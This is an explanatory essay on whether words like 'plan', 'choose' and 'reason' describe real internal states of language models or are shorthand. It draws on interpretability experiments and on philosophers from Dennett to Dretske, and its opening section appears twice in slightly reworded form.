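# Do language models plan, choose and reason internally, or are these words anthropomorphic shorthand?

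## What does it mean to say that a language model plans, chooses or reasons internally?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It takes in a question or the opening of a story, produces a likely next word, adds that word to the text and starts again. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Developers train the program on a very large body of text rather than writing the procedure that selects the words. The procedure forms during training in billions of numbers, which no one can understand just by reading them. Researchers in a field called interpretability try to work out what the procedure is, and they often describe their findings with verbs normally used for people, such as "plan", "choose" and "reason".

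In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, summarised an experiment on rhyming verse in a well-known sentence: "Claude will plan what it will say many words ahead". The company's later *A global workspace in language models* (2026) goes further, describing Claude as picking a rhyme word, thinking about a concept and reasoning silently. The strength of these claims depends on how the reader interprets the verbs.

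### Three readings of the same verb

On the full reading, Claude plans the way a person plans a speech. It has an aim, works out how to achieve it, and understands that it is doing so. On the functional reading, Claude has an internal state that functions as a plan because it represents a later word and shapes the output so that Claude produces that word. This reading leaves open whether Claude understands or experiences anything. On the shorthand reading, "plans" is a convenient summary of behaviour or computation and doesn't imply that such a state exists, just as an office worker might say that the printer is refusing to print.

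The full reading is the easiest to refute, because it fails if any part of it is missing. For example, it would be false of a model that had the right internal state but no grasp of what the state was for. The functional reading is false if the model has no such state, or if the state accompanies the later word without influencing it. The shorthand reading is harder to refute. As a habit of speech, it asserts so little that it can hardly be false, though it can lead people to expect behaviour that never comes. The stronger claim that "plan" is *only ever* shorthand when applied to a language model can be false. An internal state that functioned as a plan would refute it, which is why experiments on the insides of models matter to the dispute.

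Some everyday words already have a functional sense. Nicole Rust gives the example of memory in *What can AI teach us about 'emotions'?*, an essay in The Transmitter. For a person, remembering is an experience, while a laptop's memory is a capacity to store information and use it later. People use the word literally for laptops without supposing that a laptop experiences anything when it retrieves a file.

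Functionalism in philosophy generalises the idea by holding that a state is a belief or a desire because of the role it plays in a larger system. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) points out that functionalism can't settle questions about artificial systems until someone specifies that role. A version called narrow dispositionalism defines the role by what the system is disposed to do and think. Another version, psychofunctionalism, takes the role from an empirical theory of human cognition, which is likely to be much more demanding. A stored rhyme word might count as a plan under a loose specification but not under a strict one, so two people can both hold the functional reading and still disagree about the same experiment.

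We can also attribute mental states to a system without looking inside it. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adopts the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that a system has a belief to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by treating it as an agent with that belief. The rival, representational view requires some internal structure that expresses what the agent believes. Dennett thinks such attributions can be true, so he would reject the label "shorthand", but his test requires no particular internal state and is therefore too weak to settle what happens internally. Two programs could write the same couplets even if only one of them stored the rhyme in advance. The same paper acknowledges that the test is also awkward to apply to language models, because a change of context easily changes their apparent beliefs and they readily treat a description of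 a situation as a cue to play a role.

Philosophers disagree about whether to take mental-state claims about models literally by default. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, hold that readers should take scientists' claims of this kind literally unless someone offers a more plausible non-literal meaning. They would allow talk of knowledge, beliefs and desires, which they think can be understood in undemanding terms, but they urge more caution about conscious experience. By contrast, *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (2025) argues that the standard definitions of reasoning do not fit the computations these models carry out, and that the word carries connotations from its long history in philosophy and psychology that no one has justified applying to models.

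### How a model gets from text to the next word

Deciding between these positions takes some knowledge of how language models work. They process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-4, for example, splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics" (Millière and Buckner, *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, 2024). During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in a stretch of text. Its parameters, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside the network, start out random. After each prediction, a separate algorithm adjusts them to make the correct token slightly more likely (Quanta Magazine, *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*, 2025).

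A forward pass is one run of the trained network, which takes the text so far and produces a probability for every possible next token. The network processes the text through a series of layers. At each token position it keeps a long list of numbers, which every layer reads and adds to. According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the technical paper behind Anthropic's 2026 account, the list at the first layer encodes little more than which token is at that position, and after the last layer a single fixed multiplication turns it into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The numbers that the network computes in between are its activations. It computes them anew for every text, using parameters that stay fixed after training.

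Attention moves information between positions in the network. A later position can draw on activations from earlier ones, but not the reverse. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, gives the example "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" in his contribution to *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). At the token "Jordan", the network combines the two names and retrieves what it has stored about the man, including "basketball" and "Chicago". Nothing in the text yet indicates that a sport will be needed, and "basketball" is a poor guess for the word after "Jordan". A few tokens later, at "of", attention retrieves the sport from the "Jordan" position and the model outputs "basketball".

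So the activations at a given position can hold information that helps predict later words but not the next one. That doesn't amount to planning, since the network may simply be retrieving everything it has stored about a famous name, whether or not it turns out to be relevant. But it does remove one reason for thinking that planning is impossible, namely that a program that outputs one token at a time must also compute only one token at a time.

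### Features, probes and interventions

People can't read meaning directly from raw activations, so researchers look for features, which are patterns in the activations that they can label with a concept. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku using a substitute network of 30 million features that approximates the original. They labelled features by looking at the texts on which each one became active, and they call these brief labels very rough interpretations. In one example, they ask the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answers "Austin". Features labelled "Texas" become active before it answers, although the word appears in neither the question nor the answer.

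Researchers can also get at similar information with a probe, a small classifier trained to read one piece of information from the activations. For the Dallas case, one could collect activations from thousands of sentences about American cities, label each with the right state, and train the probe to predict the state from the activations alone. If the probe works on new sentences, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it to produce its answer. Anthropic's 2026 account compares such unused information to a scoreboard, which tracks a game accurately but doesn't affect who wins.

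Researchers test whether a pattern affects the output by intervening on it, which means suppressing, adding or swapping it during the forward pass. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "Texas" features while the model was processing the Dallas question and activated "California" features that they had found with a matching question about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento", so the later part of the computation was using whichever state the pattern represented.

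Interventions are the best evidence available, but they can mislead. Quanta Magazine reports that researchers can have strong evidence that a concept is stored in one part of a model, yet still change what the model knows about it by altering another part. In some experiments, when researchers switched off one component, others took over its function, so an intervention that has no effect does not prove that the component was unused. The published cases are also selected. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their method on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they present their published cases as proof that certain mechanisms exist. We cannot determine from these cases how often the mechanisms operate.

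### What "internally" refers to

Many current models write out intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before they answer. It looks much like a person reasoning aloud, but it is part of the model's output. Lindsey and colleagues write that a model takes reasoning steps "in its head", meaning during the forward pass rather than in a chain of thought. From here on, "internally" has the same meaning.

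A simple case from the 2026 Anthropic work separates a model's internal computation from its written output. The researchers told Claude to work out 3² − 2 while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting. Claude copied the sentence, and its output contained no sign of the arithmetic. But a technique that translates activations into words produced "nine" and then, at later layers, "seven".

Each token in a chain of thought is produced by a forward pass and becomes part of the input to the next one. The number of layers limits how many steps a model can carry out in a single pass, but writing down an intermediate result lets the model continue from it in later passes. The steps a model writes sometimes differ from the steps it computes internally, so whether they match has to be tested.

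### Why "it only predicts the next token" settles little

People who think the verbs are empty often argue that these models just predict the next token. Current models are next-token predictors at the level of mechanism, as *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) grants, but the paper objects to the word "just". Shanahan's *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) gives the most careful version of the view that the verbs are empty. Human writing contains many problems followed by attempts to solve them, so the most likely continuation of a well-phrased problem is an attempted solution, which is sometimes correct. Next-token prediction is thus enough to solve some reasoning problems the model has never seen, but the steps aren't guaranteed to be logically valid.

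Saying that a model predicts the next token can be accurate, but it leaves open whether the model plans, chooses or reasons internally. The phrase describes what training rewarded and what the model outputs, not how the network computes the probabilities. One next-token predictor might give "Austin" a high probability because it had memorised that string of words, and another because it had computed "Texas" as an intermediate step. *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* describes a model as a Markov kernel, a fixed rule that takes the current state to probabilities for the next one. On its own, this description has the same limit, because the rule could be a table or could involve intermediate steps.

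Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, argue that calling a model just a next-token predictor leaves out part of what it was optimised to do. A reductionist could go further and say that the model only multiplies numbers. Almost nobody does, because that description omits what developers optimised the multiplication to do. But developers also train most models to answer questions well or give acceptable advice, and by the same reasoning that should count too. The paper compares this to Play-Doh, which began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy once its makers started refining it as one. I find this persuasive as an argument against the word "just", but it gives little help in deciding whether models plan.

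## What does it mean to say that a language model plans, chooses or reasons internally?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given a question or the opening of a story, it produces a likely next word, adds that word to the text and repeats the process. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Developers train the program on a very large body of text instead of writing the procedure that selects the words. The training encodes that procedure in billions of numbers, which no one can understand just by reading them. Researchers in the field of interpretability try to work out what the procedure is, and they often describe their findings with verbs normally used for people, such as "plan", "choose" and "reason".

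*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), published by Claude's developer, Anthropic, summarises an experiment on rhyming verse with the sentence "Claude will plan what it will say many words ahead". Anthropic's later account, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), goes further and describes Claude as picking a rhyme word, thinking about a concept and reasoning in silence. How much these descriptions claim depends on how the reader interprets the verbs.

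### Three readings of the same verb

On the full reading, Claude has an aim, works out how to achieve it, and understands that it is doing this, as a person does when planning a speech. On the weaker, functional reading, Claude has an internal state that functions as a plan because it represents a word still to come and shapes the output so that the word appears. On the shorthand reading, "plans" is a convenient summary of behaviour or computation and doesn't imply any such state, as when an office worker says that the printer is refusing to print.

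The full reading is the easiest to refute, since it fails if any part of it is missing. For example, it would be false of a model that had the right internal state but no grasp of what the state was for. The functional reading is false if there is no such state, or if the state accompanies the later word without influencing it. People who use the word as shorthand claim so little that they can hardly be wrong, though it can be a bad habit if it leads others to expect behaviour that never comes. An internal state that functioned as a plan would refute the stronger claim that the word is only ever shorthand when applied to a language model, which is why experiments on the insides of models matter to the dispute.

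Some everyday words already have a functional sense. Nicole Rust's essay in The Transmitter, *What can AI teach us about 'emotions'?*, gives the example of memory. Remembering is an experience for a person, but a laptop's memory is a capacity to store information and use it later, and nobody who uses the word this way thinks the laptop has an inner life.

Functionalism in philosophy generalises the idea by holding that a state is a belief or a desire because of the role it plays in a larger system. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) points out that functionalism settles nothing about artificial systems until someone specifies that role. One version, narrow dispositionalism, defines the role by the system's dispositions to behave and think in certain ways. Another, psychofunctionalism, takes the role from an empirical theory of human cognition, which is likely to be more demanding. A stored rhyme word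 might count as a plan under a loose specification but not a strict one, so two people who accept the functional reading can still disagree about the same experiment.

We can also attribute mental states to a system without looking inside it. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adopts the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that a system has a belief to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by treating it as an agent with that belief. The rival, representational view requires an internal structure that expresses the belief. Dennett holds that such attributions can be true, so he might object to the label "shorthand", but his test does not require any particular internal state, so it is too weak to settle what happens internally. For example, two programs could write the same couplets even if only one stored the rhyme in advance. The test is also awkward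 to apply to language models, as the same paper acknowledges, because their apparent beliefs change easily with context and they readily treat a description of a situation as a cue to play a role.

Philosophers disagree about whether to take such claims literally by default. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, hold that readers should take mental-state claims about models literally unless someone offers a more plausible non-literal meaning. They would allow talk of knowledge, beliefs and desires, which they think people can understand in undemanding terms, but they urge more caution about conscious experience. By contrast, *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (2025) argues that the standard definitions of reasoning do not fit the computations these models carry out, and that the word's rich history in philosophy and psychology gives it misleading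 connotations.

### How a model gets from text to the next word

Deciding between these positions requires some knowledge of how language models work. They process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-4, for example, splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics" (Millière and Buckner, *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, 2024). During training, a model repeatedly predicts the token that follows a stretch of text. Its parameters, the numbers that describe the connections inside the network, start out random. After each prediction, a separate algorithm adjusts them to make the correct token slightly more likely (Quanta Magazine, *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*, 2025).

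A forward pass is one run of the network, which takes the text so far and computes a probability for every possible next token. The network's layers run one after another, and each layer reads and adds to a long list of numbers kept at each token position. According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the technical paper behind Anthropic's 2026 account, this list encodes little more at the first layer than which token is at that position, and after the last layer a single fixed multiplication turns it into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The numbers computed between input and output are called activations, and the network computes them anew for each text, using parameters that are fixed after training.

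Attention is the part of the network that moves information between positions. In these models, a later position can draw on activations from earlier ones, but not the reverse. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, gives an example in his contribution to *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). In the text "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the network combines the two names at the token "Jordan" and retrieves what it has stored about the man, including "basketball" and "Chicago". The word "sport" has not appeared yet, and "basketball" is unlikely to be the next word. A few tokens later, at "of", the network retrieves the relevant fact and the model outputs "basketball".

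So the activations at a given position can hold information that doesn't help predict the next token but does help predict later ones. That doesn't amount to planning, since the network may simply be retrieving everything it has stored about a famous name, whether or not the text will need it. But it does mean that planning can't be ruled out just because a model outputs one token at a time.

### Features, probes and interventions

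People can't interpret raw activations directly, so researchers look for features, which are patterns in the activations that they can label with a concept. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku using a substitute network that approximates the original and contains 30 million features. They labelled each feature by looking at the texts on which it became active, and they call these brief labels very rough interpretations. In one example, the model answers "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. As it computes the answer, features that the team labelled "Texas" become active, although the word appears in neither the question nor the answer.

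Researchers can also look for such information with a probe, a small classifier trained to read one piece of information out of the activations. For the Dallas case, one could collect activations from thousands of sentences about American cities, label each with the correct state, and train the probe to recover the state from the activations. If the probe works on new sentences, the activations contain the information, but the model may not use it to produce its answer. Anthropic's 2026 account compares such unused information to a scoreboard, which tracks a game without affecting it.

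Researchers test whether a pattern affects the output through an intervention, in which they suppress, add or swap the pattern during the forward pass and see what changes. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "Texas" features while the model was processing the Dallas question, and switched on "California" features found using a matching question about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento". If the "Texas" pattern had only reflected the computation without influencing it, the answer would have stayed "Austin".

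Interventions can still mislead. Quanta Magazine reports that researchers can have strong evidence that a concept is located in one part of a model and yet alter the model's knowledge of it by changing another part. In some experiments, when researchers switched off one component, others took over its function, so an intervention that has no effect does not prove that the component was unused. Selection is also a problem, because Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their method on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They present their published cases as proofs that certain mechanisms exist, but we cannot tell from these cases how often those mechanisms operate.

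### What "internally" refers to

Many current models write out intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text looks much like a person reasoning aloud, but it is output. Here, "internally" means during the forward pass, as opposed to in a chain of thought. Lindsey and colleagues mean the same thing when they write that a model takes reasoning steps "in its head".

In an example from Anthropic's 2026 account, Claude did a calculation internally that didn't appear in its output. The researchers told Claude to work out 3² − 2 while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting. Claude copied the sentence and wrote nothing about arithmetic. But when the researchers used a technique that translates activations into words, they found "nine" and then, at later layers, "seven".

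The two kinds of computation interact. A forward pass produces each token in a chain of thought, and that token becomes part of the input to the next pass. The number of layers limits how many steps fit into a single pass, but a model can write down a result and use it from the first layer of the next pass. The written steps sometimes don't match the unwritten ones, so whether they match has to be tested separately.

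### Why "it only predicts the next token" settles little

People who think "plan", "choose" and "reason" are empty words when applied to language models often argue that the models just predict the next token. Current models do work by predicting the next token, as *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) accepts, but that paper counts the word "just" as a misconception. Shanahan's *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) gives a careful version of the skeptical view. Human writing contains many problems followed by solutions, so the most likely continuation of a well-phrased problem is an attempt to solve it, and sometimes that attempt is correct. Next-token prediction is therefore enough to solve some reasoning problems that were not in the training data, but it does not guarantee that the steps are logically valid.

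It can be true that a language model predicts the next token, and still be an open question whether it plans, chooses or reasons internally. The phrase "predicts the next token" describes what training rewarded and what the model outputs, but not how the network computes the probabilities. Of two networks that both predict the next token, one might give "Austin" a high probability because it had memorised that string of words, and the other because it had worked out "Texas" as an intermediate step.

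Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) argue in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* that describing a model only as a token predictor leaves out other things it was trained to do. A reductionist could go further and say that the model only crunches numbers, but almost nobody does, because that description leaves out what the developers optimised the number-crunching to do. Developers usually go on to train their models to answer questions well or give acceptable advice, and by the same reasoning a description should include those functions too. The paper compares this to Play-Doh, which began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy once its makers started refining it as one. The argument is a reason to drop the word "just", but it does little to show that models plan, since a system could have the function of answering questions and do it without looking ahead.

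A more serious objection is that, even if what happens inside a model is an open question, next-token training seems unlikely to produce a plan there. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) offers a counterexample meant to make precise the common intuition that next-token predictors are ill-suited to planning. It attributes the failure to next-token prediction rather than to the transformer, the network design that nearly all current models share. However, later positions draw on earlier activations, so a training adjustment that improves a late prediction can also change the earlier computation that fed it, and this can favour preparation. Neither argument removes the need to examine models directly. Anthropic's researchers expected their rhyming experiment to show a model improvising word by word, but reported that it planned ahead.

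### Why fluent output settles little either

The reverse mistake is to infer the inner process from the quality of the text. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, now usually called Blockhead, whose conversation nobody could distinguish from an adult human's. Its programmers had worked out a good reply in advance to everything a questioner might say, and the machine only looked the replies up. Millière and Buckner report a consensus among philosophers that such a machine would not be intelligent, because intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its behaviour. They argue that language models are more than Blockheads, but they take the worry seriously, because a model's trillions of tokens of training data may include a given test question and its answer.

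People are also poor judges of whether a language model plans, chooses or reasons. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (2022) discusses the Eliza effect, the tendency to credit a machine with understanding and agency when it shows even slight signs of humanlike language. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that fluent dialogue and apparent memory of earlier conversations make computation look like understanding or intention.

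Bad output is no more reliable as a guide to whether a model reasons. Language models have had trouble counting the letter "r" in "strawberry", but Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues attribute this apparent failure of elementary reasoning more to tokens than to poor reasoning. If the word reaches the model as "str", "aw" and "berry", the model has no direct access to the letters.

### Consciousness is a separate question

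The functional reading leaves open whether a model feels anything, and none of the evidence so far bears directly on that question. Block also distinguishes access consciousness from phenomenal consciousness. A state is access-conscious if it is available for reasoning, report and the control of action, and phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* treats access as purely functional and takes no position on how it relates to subjective experience.

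Not everyone accepts that access consciousness and phenomenal consciousness are distinct. In their part of the 2026 commentary, Patrick Butlin and three co-authors note that Dennett and some neuroscientists take access to be all there is to consciousness, while others doubt that phenomenal consciousness is possible in AI at all. Butlin and his co-authors find strong evidence that some models have internal representations available for report and flexible reasoning, but remain highly uncertain whether those models have experiences. Inferring experiences from such representations requires a theory of consciousness as an extra premise, which the experiments do not provide.

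## Does a night light choose to turn on?

People use mental verbs for devices far simpler than a language model. A plug-in night light comes on at dusk and goes off in the morning, and its owner might say it decides when it is dark. This misleads nobody, because anyone who knows a little electronics can explain the behaviour completely. The circuit below is hypothetical and uses round numbers.

A 5-volt supply drives current through two resistors in a row. One is an ordinary 10 kΩ resistor (10,000 ohms). The other is a photoresistor, a component whose resistance falls as more light reaches it. They share the 5 volts in proportion to their resistances, so a photoresistor of resistance R gets

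V = 5 × R / (R + 10 kΩ)

In daylight R might be 1 kΩ, so the photoresistor's share is 5 × 1/11, or about 0.45 volts. In the dark R might be 100 kΩ, and the share rises to 5 × 100/110, or about 4.55 volts. A comparator, a chip whose output depends on which of two voltages is higher, switches on the lamp when the photoresistor's share exceeds 2.5 volts, which happens when R exceeds 10 kΩ.

The device contains nothing else. It keeps no record of yesterday, and while the lamp is on, no part of the circuit represents the option of leaving it off. "It decided it was dark" is therefore shorthand. A language model is also a mechanism, and someone could in principle write out every multiplication it performs. Whether "it decided" is also shorthand when said of a model depends on what the night light lacks, and people have disagreed about devices like the night light for more than eighty years.

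### What feedback adds

Designers normally shield the photoresistor from the lamp, so the lamp's light doesn't affect the reading. If the bulb burns out, the comparator still stays switched on all night.

Without the shield, the night light may flicker. Suppose R reaches 12 kΩ at dusk. The photoresistor's share is then 2.73 volts, so the lamp comes on. If the lamp's own light lowers R to 8 kΩ, the share drops to 2.22 volts, the lamp goes off, and the cycle starts again. A common fix is to use two thresholds, for example on above 3 volts and off below 2. The lamp then comes on when R reaches 15 kΩ, and if its light lowers R to 9 kΩ, the share is still about 2.4 volts, so the lamp stays on.

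A thermostat depends on a loop of this kind. It turns on the heating, the heating warms the room, and the warmer room changes the reading that controls the heating. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) based a scientific account of purpose on such loops. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the paper grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build an anti-aircraft predictor, which had to forecast where an aircraft would be when a shell arrived.

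Rosenblueth and colleagues call behaviour purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed at a final condition. A clock's behaviour isn't purposeful in this sense, even though its maker had a purpose, because its movement doesn't tend towards a final condition. They count a target-seeking torpedo as purposeful because its distance from the target controls its course. They use the term "negative feedback" for this kind of control, in which the remaining error guides the behaviour. They also describe how it can fail when a machine steers towards a moving light. If the machine overshoots, it may get a stronger signal in the other direction, overshoot again by more, and eventually miss the light.

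This account groups the shielded night light with the clock and groups the thermostat with the torpedo. The unshielded night light is harder to classify. If it flickers quickly, its average brightness stays near the level at which the comparator switches, so the device regulates brightness much as a thermostat regulates temperature, although nobody intended this. A designer can evidently add feedback just by leaving out the plastic shield. Rosenblueth and colleagues deliberately ignore the inner structure of the objects they classify, so an object can be "purposeful" in their sense whether or not anything inside it represents the goal.

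The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, calls simple behaviour of this sort "wantlike" in *The Road to Wanting*, on the website If Anyone Builds It. A rock rolling downhill doesn't count, but an object that kept changing course to avoid getting stuck in ravines would. A thermostat just about counts, because it keeps a house between 70°F and 74°F under a fairly wide range of conditions. It doesn't predict the consequences of its actions, search through possible actions or learn from what happens. If its thermometer sticks at 67°F, it keeps running the heater indefinitely.

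### Does a thermostat have beliefs?

John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, thought it was legitimate to say that a night light chooses to turn on. He argued in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979) that ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps people understand, predict or repair the machine. One of his examples is a thermostat that turns the heat off one degree above the set temperature and on one degree below it. He ascribes to it three possible beliefs (the room is too cold, too hot or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. He says it has no opinion about whether the heat is on and doesn't understand the concept "too cold".

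McCarthy admits that nobody needs these beliefs to understand a thermostat, and that he ascribes them partly as a provocation. His better examples are about repair. When the upstairs of his house overheated, he wondered whether one thermostat mistakenly believed that the rooms were cold or another mistakenly believed that the water was. The cause was a stuck valve, so a controller had "tried" to shut off the hot water and "couldn't". The mental words distinguish a wrong reading from a command that had no effect. He adds that even someone with a program's complete listing may be unable to observe its current state, and that simulating it may be a billion times too slow. Interpretability researchers are in a similar position, since they have every parameter of a model and still need a shorter description.

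Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, objected to the claim that simple devices have beliefs. He grants that people say an automatic door, which works much like a night light, "knows when to open because of its photoelectric cell", but he considers such talk metaphorical. Tools are extensions of our purposes, so we find it natural to describe them in terms that really apply to us. He thinks that a theory of mind on which a thermostat has beliefs in the same sense as our spouses and children fails to distinguish things that have minds from things that don't, which it was supposed to explain. He holds that whether a system has a mind must be a fact about the system and can't depend on who is looking at it.

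McCarthy answered in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980) that he did not ascribe beliefs to telephones, light switches or calculators. He ascribed beliefs to a system only where doing so was the best way to express what someone knows about it. For example, an adult can tell a child that a candle held under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot, and the child will correctly expect the furnace to shut off. He compared the thermostat to 0 and 1, which belong in the number system even though nobody needs a number system to deal with an empty set or a single object.

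The candle example also applies to the night light. A child who is told that covering the sensor makes the light "think it is night" can predict what it will do, whether or not it uses feedback. So a device with one comparator can meet McCarthy's standard, and meeting it doesn't show that a language model does anything more. Searle, by contrast, holds that no formal program is sufficient for understanding, whatever principles it works on, so no finding about a model's computation would change his verdict. His argument challenges the full reading of "choose" but not the functional one.

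### Dennett's enriched thermostat

Dennett's approach, introduced in the previous section as a test for belief, distinguishes three ways of predicting what a system will do, which Dennett (1981) calls stances in *True Believers*. From the physical stance, one would calculate the night light's voltages. From the design stance, one would assume it works as its makers intended and expect it to come on in the dark. From the intentional stance, one would suppose it wants the room lit at night and believes night has come.

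The intentional stance adds nothing in the case of the night light. Dennett gives a similar example, in which a lectern is said to believe it is at the centre of the civilised world and to want above all to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern will not move, but everyone already knew that. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes the further condition that talk of beliefs and desires is worthwhile when it unites behaviours that no single mechanical explanation covers, as when an animal seeks food in many ways in response to different sensory inputs. The night light does not meet this condition, because a comparison of two voltages explains everything it does.

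Dennett then grants the thermostat about half a dozen beliefs, for the sake of argument, before taking most of their content away. The thermostat has no concept of heat or of a boiler, and with other attachments the same mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. We could repurpose the night light in the same way by replacing its lamp with a heater and its photoresistor with a thermistor whose resistance rises as it cools and equals 10 kΩ at 25°C. The rest of the circuit would stay the same, but the high voltage that used to occur in the dark would now occur in the cold.

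Dennett then improves the thermostat in stages. It gets an eye that can recognise shivering occupants, an ear so that people can tell it how cold they are, and enough geography to conclude that Winnipeg in December is probably cold. It chooses its own fuel, buys from the cheapest reliable dealer and checks the weather stripping. With each improvement, its internal states have more causes and effects, and the same control system could do fewer other jobs. Eventually nobody can imagine another setting in which it would work. At that point, he says, it has beliefs about heat and about this very room, though he draws no sharp line where beliefs begin.

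So versatile systems have to meet a stricter standard under his test than simple ones. He thinks nothing could be predictable in this way over such a wide range of situations without a rich internal organisation, which he calls a severe constraint on the insides of a genuine believer. That is a reason to expect some elaborate structure inside a language model, but we can't infer from it whether the structure includes a plan or a set of options.

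*The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition* argues that the intentional stance is the best available way to explain the behaviour of language models. In the comments, one reader extends it to almost any sensor in a circuit, and calls a thermometer wired to a light "intentional about freezing temperatures". Another replies that the intentional stance for thermostats is different from the one for humans. Nobody who says that a thermostat "wants" something expects it to make long-term plans. So saying that a language model "wants to help" predicts very little until the speaker says what else should follow from it.

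### When does meaning explain behaviour?

The thermistor example shows that what a state stands for depends on what it is connected to. The philosopher Fred Dretske started from such connections. *Robot Intentionality IV*, a set of course notes from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, uses his example of a compass. The needle is, in a very thin sense, about magnetic north because magnetic north causes it to point that way. The night light's voltage is about darkness in the same sense.

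Indication of this kind is everywhere, so Dretske's book *Explaining Behavior* (1988) argues for a stricter condition. A state's meaning explains behaviour only if the state causes the behaviour *because of* what it indicates. When a soprano's high note shatters a glass, the meaning of the word she is singing plays no part in breaking it.

A night light's voltage indicates darkness and switches on the lamp. It controls the lamp because it indicates darkness, but only by way of an engineer who knew how photoresistors behave and wired one to a lamp for that reason. Dennett's example of a vending machine, quoted in teaching material from Rutgers, depends on people in a similar way. The machine enters a certain state when someone inserts a quarter, and sometimes when someone inserts a worthless slug. Accepting the slug counts as a mistake because of the job people have given the machine. For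 Dretske, learning is different. When an animal learns that a tone precedes food, an internal state that tracks the tone comes to control the animal's movements because it tracks the tone, and no engineer has to notice the connection.

Language models resemble the learner because training, rather than a designer, connected the "Texas" features that Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude to the word "Austin". Training strengthened that connection because it improved predictions, presumably by tracking which state Dallas is in. However, Dretske did not think that every process of this kind gives a system its own reasons for acting. He thought that natural selection explains why there are animals with a certain instinct, but does not make the instinct any individual animal's own reason for acting. Training looks more like learning than like natural selection, since it alters one network step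 by step instead of selecting among many individuals, but an outside algorithm makes the changes and they stop when training ends. On Dretske's view, then, a trained network really does differ from a night light, but in how its connections arose. This difference doesn't show that the network compares alternatives, because a trained reflex would differ from a night light in the same way.

### Comparing the two descriptions

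Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn the choice of description into a calculation. A device hypothesis specifies the output for each input. An agent hypothesis specifies a goal and assumes that the system mostly does what would achieve it. Each hypothesis assigns a probability to the behaviour that an observer has seen. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

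Imagine a night light in a sealed box with sockets for two lamps. The device hypothesis is that the box powers the first socket whenever it is dark. The agent hypothesis is that the box wants the room lit at night and will use whichever lamp works. Suppose the two hypotheses start out equally likely, and each gives 90% probability to the behaviour it predicts. On ordinary nights both predict that the first lamp will come on, so even a hundred such nights leave the odds unchanged. Then the first bulb burns out, and for three nights the box keeps powering the dead bulb. The probability of this is 0.9³, or 0.729, under the device hypothesis and 0.1³, or 0.001, under the agent hypothesis. The probability that the box is an agent therefore falls from 50% to about 0.14%.

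Someone could keep the agent hypothesis by adding that the box falsely believes the first bulb still works. But that makes the description longer, and the idealised version of the method gives longer descriptions less initial weight.

Orseau and colleagues tried their method on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. In the device hypotheses, each move depended only on the previous move and on what was directly in front of the triangle. In the agent hypotheses, the triangle was heading for one of the balloons. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, the device description was hundreds of millions of times more probable. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent description was about 900 times more probable. The agent description was also more probable when the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, though 36 would have been enough.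 The method classed a triangle that turned whenever it met a wall as a device, because a simple rule about turning accounted for its path, even though the triangle might seem to want to avoid walls.

The method works from behaviour alone, and its results depend on what the observer already knows. Orseau and colleagues consider the thermostat a borderline case, because "if it's too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. They also discuss the policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. This network proposes moves, and it plays well even without the search through future positions that normally accompanies it. A mechanical description would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short, so there is a strong case for the agent description even though the network is entirely reactive.

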